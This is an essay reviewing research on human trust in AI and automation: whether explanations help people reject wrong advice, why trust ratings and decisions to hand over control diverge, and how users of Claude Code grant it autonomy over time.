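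In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some users similarly took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the system's decision was unreliable. People who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more often, while people who used the underlying evidence said they relied on the AI less. These correlations were small, with self-reported reliance accounting for about 7% of the variance in how often people used explanations. The correlations also don't show whether using evidence makes people more cautious or whether cautious people look for evidence.

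An explanation can also leave out uncertainty that the model's own confidence scores would show. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared how confident a model was in its answers with how confident people were after reading those answers with a standard explanation. The model's confidence matched its accuracy much better than people's confidence did. When people misjudged the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions, they mostly overestimated it.

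Longer explanations may well add to this overconfidence. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research in which people favoured longer and more detailed explanations, and developers often train language models on what people prefer. Training that rewards length for its own sake can make answers more convincing without making them more likely to be right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. These gains call for the same care as the invented example.

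According to the paper, the results don't justify concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong recommendations (p = 0.39), although the estimate is compatible with a modest difference in either direction. The simplest interpretation of the gain is that people accepted somewhat more advice from an AI that was usually right.

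### Showing users the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the maker can show users this reasoning trace or a summary of it. A reader could use a trace to find the step where the argument goes wrong, which might make it more useful than reasons added afterwards. But a long trace has more in common with the maze's list of turns than with its highlighted path.

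*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) proposes to measure whether people can see how the steps in an LLM's reasoning depend on one another, find the faulty one and adjust their trust to the evidence. The same reasoning can be presented in different formats, such as a plan followed by its execution or a series of smaller problems. The reason for comparing these formats is again effort, since people can check a step only if they can find it, and tend to check only if it is easy.

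An experiment on reasoning traces also has to distinguish better judgement from greater willingness to accept the AI's answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant sees four right and four wrong answers from an AI, which helps separate the two. The study has five groups, including one that gets the full reasoning trace with each answer and another that gets a summary.

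When half of the AI's answers are wrong, people's accuracy depends on the gap between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, so an explanation that only makes them accept more answers doesn't improve accuracy. With the acceptance rates from the invented example, they would judge 67.5% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.5% with them. The drawback is that few people would keep using an AI that is wrong half the time, and participants who notice its mistakes may become unusually suspicious.

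A model's reasoning can also be flawed when its answer is correct, and vice versa. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examines this with moral questions about pictures, each shown with a model's yes-or-no answer and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers added omissions, contradictions and invented details to the reasoning and varied how confident it sounded. This makes it possible to test whether people notice bad reasoning or judge it only by whether they agree with the answer.

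The difference matters because a flaw in the reasoning does not always justify rejecting the answer. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and its reasoning contains a visible flaw in 10% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, eight right ones and six wrong ones would have flawed reasoning. A user who rejected all fourteen would do slightly worse than one who accepted everything, but a user who checked those fourteen more closely could catch the six mistakes.

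### How general is the pattern?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either comparison.

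This result fits the experiments in which gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice largely cancelled out, but it doesn't show that the same happened in other experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed overall performance, not how often people accepted wrong advice. They also mostly compared different experiments, so those with explanations may have differed from the others in task, AI or participants.

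The relative skill of people and AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same procedure for different tasks. With bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to follow the AI.

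Explanations may therefore be least useful to the people who most need advice. Someone who knows birds can see that an explanation citing a "red breast" doesn't fit the picture, but people who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one have little basis for judging the AI's reasons for calling a review fake.

The results of a later analysis seem more favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and combine studies of generative AI, including language models. By late October 2026, the analysis covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, this time by 0.35. The improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

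That link does not show that explanations help people reject wrong advice. If the AI is better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will help them do better than they would alone. Suppose the AI in the invented example were right 95 times in 100. Explanations would then raise people's score from 83 to 89, although people would still accept 65% of the wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link for the harder test, which compares people using the AI with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

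The researchers also call these results exploratory. They compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have had other advantages. Reported improvements over people working alone tended to be larger in smaller experiments, which can be a sign of selective publication. The AI agents may also have made unnoticed mistakes, because the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

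### What more accurate models might change

As models improve, accepting more of their advice does less harm and more good. An explanation that raised acceptance of right and wrong advice by the amounts in the invented example would lower people's accuracy with an AI that is right 60% of the time, but raise it with one that is right 95% of the time. Findings that explanations have little net effect on accuracy may therefore not hold for newer models, even if people are no better at spotting mistakes. With the 95% AI, though, people would do even better by accepting every answer, which would give them 95 of 100 right instead of 89.

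People also have less reason to check a more accurate model. Suppose the planner in the earlier example is wrong on only 5% of the hard routes. Accepting a route unchecked now loses the dispatcher 0.5 minutes on average, while checking it with the explanation takes 1.2 minutes. She stops checking, so she sends out five wrong routes in every hundred hard ones, whereas she sent out none when the planner was worse and she checked them all. She still saves time, since each route used to take up 1.8 minutes. But if the wrong routes delay ambulances and the delay doesn't affect her, her choice may be bad for the patients.

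People in Kim and colleagues' experiment relied less on answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. If newer models contradict themselves less often but still make mistakes, users will lose a cue that helped them. Sources should be a more lasting cue, because a reader can compare an answer with an outside document however fluent the answer is.

Higher accuracy also makes the question harder to study. Bansal and colleagues showed each participant 50 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. If a model were right 98% of the time, a participant would have to read about 400 reviews to see eight mistakes, which would take nearly two hours at 17 seconds a review. Experimenters can add mistakes to save time, but a participant who sees a mistake in about one review in six has far more reason to check the AI's advice than a user of the real model, who would see one in fifty.

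## Why do trust ratings and decisions to hand over control come apart?

Indirect information can change people's trust in a system without a detectable effect on whether they hand over control to it. In De Vries and Midden's study, reviews changed students' trust in a route planner but did not detectably affect whether they chose to plan routes automatically or by hand. Information can also affect reliance without clearly changing trust. In the experiment with drone photographs, the form of an accuracy figure made no clear difference to trust but greatly changed how often people accepted the detector's result when it reported nothing.

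Small samples may explain some of these results, but several other factors could also make people's trust ratings differ from their decisions to hand over control. Experiments can test most of these factors.

### How closely trust and use go together

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and how much they used or followed it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Patton's dissertation, *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use*, gives the individual figures from a similar review. The 25 correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in use. The extremes come from small samples. Muir and Moray found correlations of 0.71 and −0.16 in samples of six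 people each, and Lee and Moray found −0.23 among 18 operators.

These correlations compare different people, so they don't show what happens when information changes a person's trust. For example, a good review might raise every dispatcher's trust by ten points and lead one in ten to switch to automatic mode, regardless of their initial trust. The correlation between trust and use among the review's readers could then be zero, even though the review increased both.

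Patton and Wickens found that when experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. If information about the automation also affects trust twice as much as use, and both measures vary equally between people, detecting the change in use takes about four times as many participants as detecting the change in trust. A study could then easily make it seem that a review of the automation changed only trust.

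### Self-confidence

Lee and Moray's rule that people hand over a task when they trust the machine more than themselves could explain why trust ratings don't always match decisions. If two dispatchers trust the planner equally, one may hand over the routing while the other keeps it because she is more confident in her own routes.

If the rule is right, trust alone cannot fully predict use. Suppose trust and self-confidence vary equally and independently, half of all people choose automatic mode, and everyone follows the rule exactly. Trust will then correlate at about 0.56 with a single choice of mode. If trust ratings correlate at 0.8 with real trust, they will correlate at about 0.45 with that choice. This is still three times the average correlation in the dissertation, so self-confidence probably explains only part of the gap between trust ratings and use.

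The rule also implies that trust minus self-confidence will predict people's use of a system better than trust alone. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested something close to this with 160 people, who judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Participants judged 40 pairs alone and another 40 after seeing a simulated face-recognition system's answer for each pair. They knew the system was right 95% of the time. Before the second set, they rated their trust in the system and their self-confidence from 0 to 10.

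Average accuracy rose from 82% to 91% with the system's help. Carragher and colleagues measured each person's improvement as a share of the errors that person had made alone. This improvement correlated at 0.32 with trust minus self-confidence and at 0.18 with trust alone, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. For a simpler measure, accuracy with the system's help, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.25, so subtracting self-confidence added very little. Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of reliance, because people could improve their scores by following the system's answers or by catching its mistakes.

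Patton tested the rule on automation that people could switch on and off. In a warehouse task and a search for hostile ships, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder did not lower people's self-confidence or increase their use of the automation, which is consistent with the idea that difficulty matters mainly by making people doubt themselves.

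In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) found no support for the rule. Eighty students played factory inspectors who looked at pictures of vertical bars and decided whether to pass or reject each product. An alarm system then showed them a green cue for "pass" or a red one for "reject". The cues were right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the other half. Half of each group were also told after every decision whether it was correct.

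| System and feedback | Trust afterwards (1–5) | Reliance on green cues | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% system, feedback | 3.4 | 1.2 | 89% |
| 90% system, no feedback | 3.3 | 0.6 | 84% |
| 70% system, feedback | 2.1 | 0.5 | 79% |
| 70% system, no feedback | 2.4 | 0.2 | 79% |

(The reliance score shows how much more reluctant students became to sort out a product when the cue was green. The accuracy figures are rough conversions from a published sensitivity score.)

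Working alone, the students were right about 81% of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer reason that the students should therefore have always followed the better system, which was right 90% of the time, and ignored the worse one, but the students did neither. Those with the better system were right less often than the system was, especially without feedback, and those with the worse one did worse than they had alone. Before the main task, the students trusted the worse system much less than they trusted themselves (2.53 against 3.48), but they still followed it to some extent. Their self-confidence did not detectably correlate with how far they followed either system.

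This is weaker evidence against the rule than it seems. The students saw a cue for every product, so they could rely on the system a little without handing over control, whereas Lee and Moray's operators had to choose between running the pumps themselves and leaving them to the automation. A study of 80 people could also easily miss a correlation of −0.2 between self-confidence and reliance.

Trust correlated with reliance on green cues at 0.31. But the better system raised both, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.25. Among students who had the same system, trust probably predicted this reliance very weakly.

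Feedback increased reliance on both systems but had no significant effect on trust. Perhaps the students relied on the systems more because feedback made them doubt their own judgement. They reported more confidence with feedback, but they were rating decisions made with the system's help, so their answers can't show how confident they were in their own judgement.

### Workload and effort

People may hand over a task simply because they have too much to do. Suppose the dispatcher picks the best route 85% of the time and the planner 75%, and she knows both figures. If she has time for every car, she should plot all the routes herself. But if 30 cars need routes in an hour and she can plot only 20, she will send 17 on the best route and leave ten waiting. Handing over all 30 would give her 22 or 23 best routes, although her trust and self-confidence haven't changed. (She would do better still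 to plot 20 and leave ten to the planner.)

Trust predicted none of the three measures of automation use among the US Army aviators, who did four tasks at once. Their use of automation depended more on the task. Across 68 trials, Ranes and colleagues recorded unprompted use in 59 for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring the aircraft's systems. Aviators reported an average workload of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one.

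Aviators' use of the automation did not detectably differ between 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both good enough, which is plausible if they had no time to do the task themselves. However, aviators who used the automation more scored higher but did not report a lower workload, so it is unclear how much it eased their work.

To show that workload can change use without changing trust, an experiment would have to assign extra work at random and find that people hand over more control while their trust and self-confidence stay the same. Biros and others found in 2004 that people with a higher workload relied more on automation. In Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), people who reported a higher workload trusted automation less. Both findings can be true, because a busy person may rely on a machine she doubts. But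 the few studies that varied workload and measured both trust and use show no consistent pattern. Patton's dissertation describes one by Chien and others in which people with more to do trusted the automation more and followed its alerts more often, but relied on it less when it gave no alert. In another, by Zhang and Yang, workload affected neither trust nor reliance.

The 126 students in that experiment chose one of three routes for a military convoy. An automated map recommended one route, and an intelligence officer in a video recommended another. Pearson and colleagues suggest that busy students may have felt that evaluating the map wasn't worth the effort. The workload questionnaire didn't suit the task well, though, and responses to its items were not very consistent with one another.

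Switching and checking also take effort, which could keep people in one mode whatever they think of the machine. In an experiment that Patton cites, people who had trained for seven hours changed between levels of automation more often than newcomers, partly because it took them less thought. But more training also gives people more experience of the automation, so a better test would make switching or checking easier for a randomly chosen group. If use changed and trust ratings did not, effort would explain the gap between them. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments made checking easier and reduced the acceptance of wrong advice, but only in the largest mazes.

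### Risk

The dispatcher may trust the planner just as much with an ambulance as with a parcel, but check the ambulance's route because a mistake could kill someone. An experiment could test this by randomly varying how serious a mistake would be. If people's decisions to hand over control changed but their trust ratings did not, risk would explain the gap between the two.

Studies have found opposite effects of risk on reliance. In an earlier experiment, Lyons and Stokes gave 40 people conflicting human and automated advice and found that they relied on the automation more when the risk was higher. Wiczorek and Meyer cite a 2016 study of their own in which people did more of the work manually as the risk rose.

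Pearson and colleagues measured trust instead. Students who saw more risk in the convoy task trusted the human officer more, but their trust in the map was unrelated to perceived risk. The students answered the questions about risk and trust after choosing a route, so their choice may have influenced their answers. The researchers did not report how risk was related to the routes students chose, and they recommend that future studies measure trust and reliance together.

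### The wish to stay in charge

Wiczorek and Meyer think their students treated the alarm system as a teammate. People who have a helper may feel they ought to use it even if it is poor, and ought to contribute something themselves even if it is better than they are. Harvey and Fischer saw a similar pattern in 1997 when people advised each other. Experts accepted about 20% of the advice from novices, and even novices accepted no more than 40% of the advice they received.

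Participants in the face-matching experiment also seem to have planned to use their own judgment instead of always copying the system. They could have scored 95% by copying it, but 79% of them predicted that they would score less than that with its help. Some may have doubted the stated accuracy, since on average they estimated the system's accuracy at 88%. But they expected to score only 81.5% on average with its help, which is lower than their estimate for the system alone.

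If people mainly want a say, they should follow more advice when they have some control over its source, even if that control does nothing to improve the advice. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, came close to testing this with 181 people who rated how well three fictional applicants fitted a job. Participants gave a first rating, saw a recommendation from a supposed AI and then gave a final rating. The researchers calculated the weight of advice:

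(final rating − first rating) / (recommendation − first rating)

A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely.

| What participants could do or were told | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation | 0.06 |
| They could set the AI's priorities | 0.30 |
| A colleague used the AI to make the recommendation | 0.25 |
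| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations | 0.33 |

Only the last group differed significantly from the first after a correction for multiple comparisons. But verification raised the weight of advice by 0.27 and setting priorities raised it by 0.24, so the experiment gives no good reason to think that one works and the other doesn't. (The published overall test also implies 187 participants instead of 181.)

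The priorities that participants set had no effect on the recommendations. If setting them made people follow more advice, the feeling of control may have been enough. Or people may have trusted the system more because they expected better advice after adjusting it. Verification is just as ambiguous, because people learn from it about the quality of the advice as well as about who is in control. Zysk and colleagues did not measure trust, so their results can't separate these explanations. Participants in every group also made the final decision themselves, and people who welcome advice when they can overrule it might still refuse to let the AI choose the applicant.

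### Ratings and choices that don't match

Trust ratings and decisions to hand over control may sometimes fail to match because of how they are measured. After each trial, the aviators gave one trust score for all of the automation, but they used the automation far more for some jobs than for others. A single score can't predict those differences. In the Tetris experiment, the count of delegations covered a whole game, although reputation could fully affect only the first decision.

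Measures of behaviour can also be noisy. Suppose a participant in the hiring experiment rates an applicant at 69, the AI recommends 70, and she then changes her rating to 66. Her weight of advice is −3, although her first rating was only one point from the AI's recommendation. A few values like this can outweigh the ordinary ones in a group of 45 people.

The dissertation suggests that eye movements may be a better behavioural sign of trust than use is, because people who trusted automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. But that average comes from only two studies, with 41 people in total. Looking less can also be a sign of a heavy workload. In a study by Karpinsky and others, people with a higher workload looked at the automated task less and trusted the automation less.

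Researchers could make a fairer comparison by asking the dispatcher, just before she chooses a mode for each of many routes, how far she trusts the planner with that route. If her answers predicted her choices well, better measurement would remove much of the mismatch between trust ratings and decisions. Otherwise, researchers would have to examine effort, risk or the wish to stay in charge as explanations.

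### How much freedom people give coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from everyday work. It examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which can take actions such as editing files or running code. By default, users must approve each action, but they can let the agent act without approval.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

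If automatic approval showed trust and interruptions showed distrust, experienced users would have more of both. Anthropic's explanation is that they supervise differently: new users approve each step in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when necessary. The reasons for interrupting fit this account. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves. (Claude did the sorting, so these shares may contain errors.)

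People may also hand over control because checking takes too much effort. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's programming interface, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks. One reason Anthropic gives is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People may therefore give an agent the most freedom on the tasks that are hardest to check, without trusting it more on those tasks.

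Anthropic describes the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but it did not ask users how much they trusted the agent. Some may have discovered the setting or grown tired of approving every action. The share could also rise because users who approve actions manually are more likely to leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the 80 do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour.

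These data also cannot isolate the effect of indirect information. They track experience, but as users gained it, they may also have read reviews, heard from colleagues and worked with newer versions of the agent. A later Anthropic report puts average use at 20 hours a week, so most regular users will have seen plenty of the agent's work firsthand.

What people have heard about an agent is more likely to matter in their first few sessions. Some new users turn on automatic approval in those sessions, letting the agent proceed without asking, but Anthropic's figures don't show what those users had heard about it. To find out whether it mattered, the company would have to randomly vary what new users read before their first session and record who turned on automatic approval.
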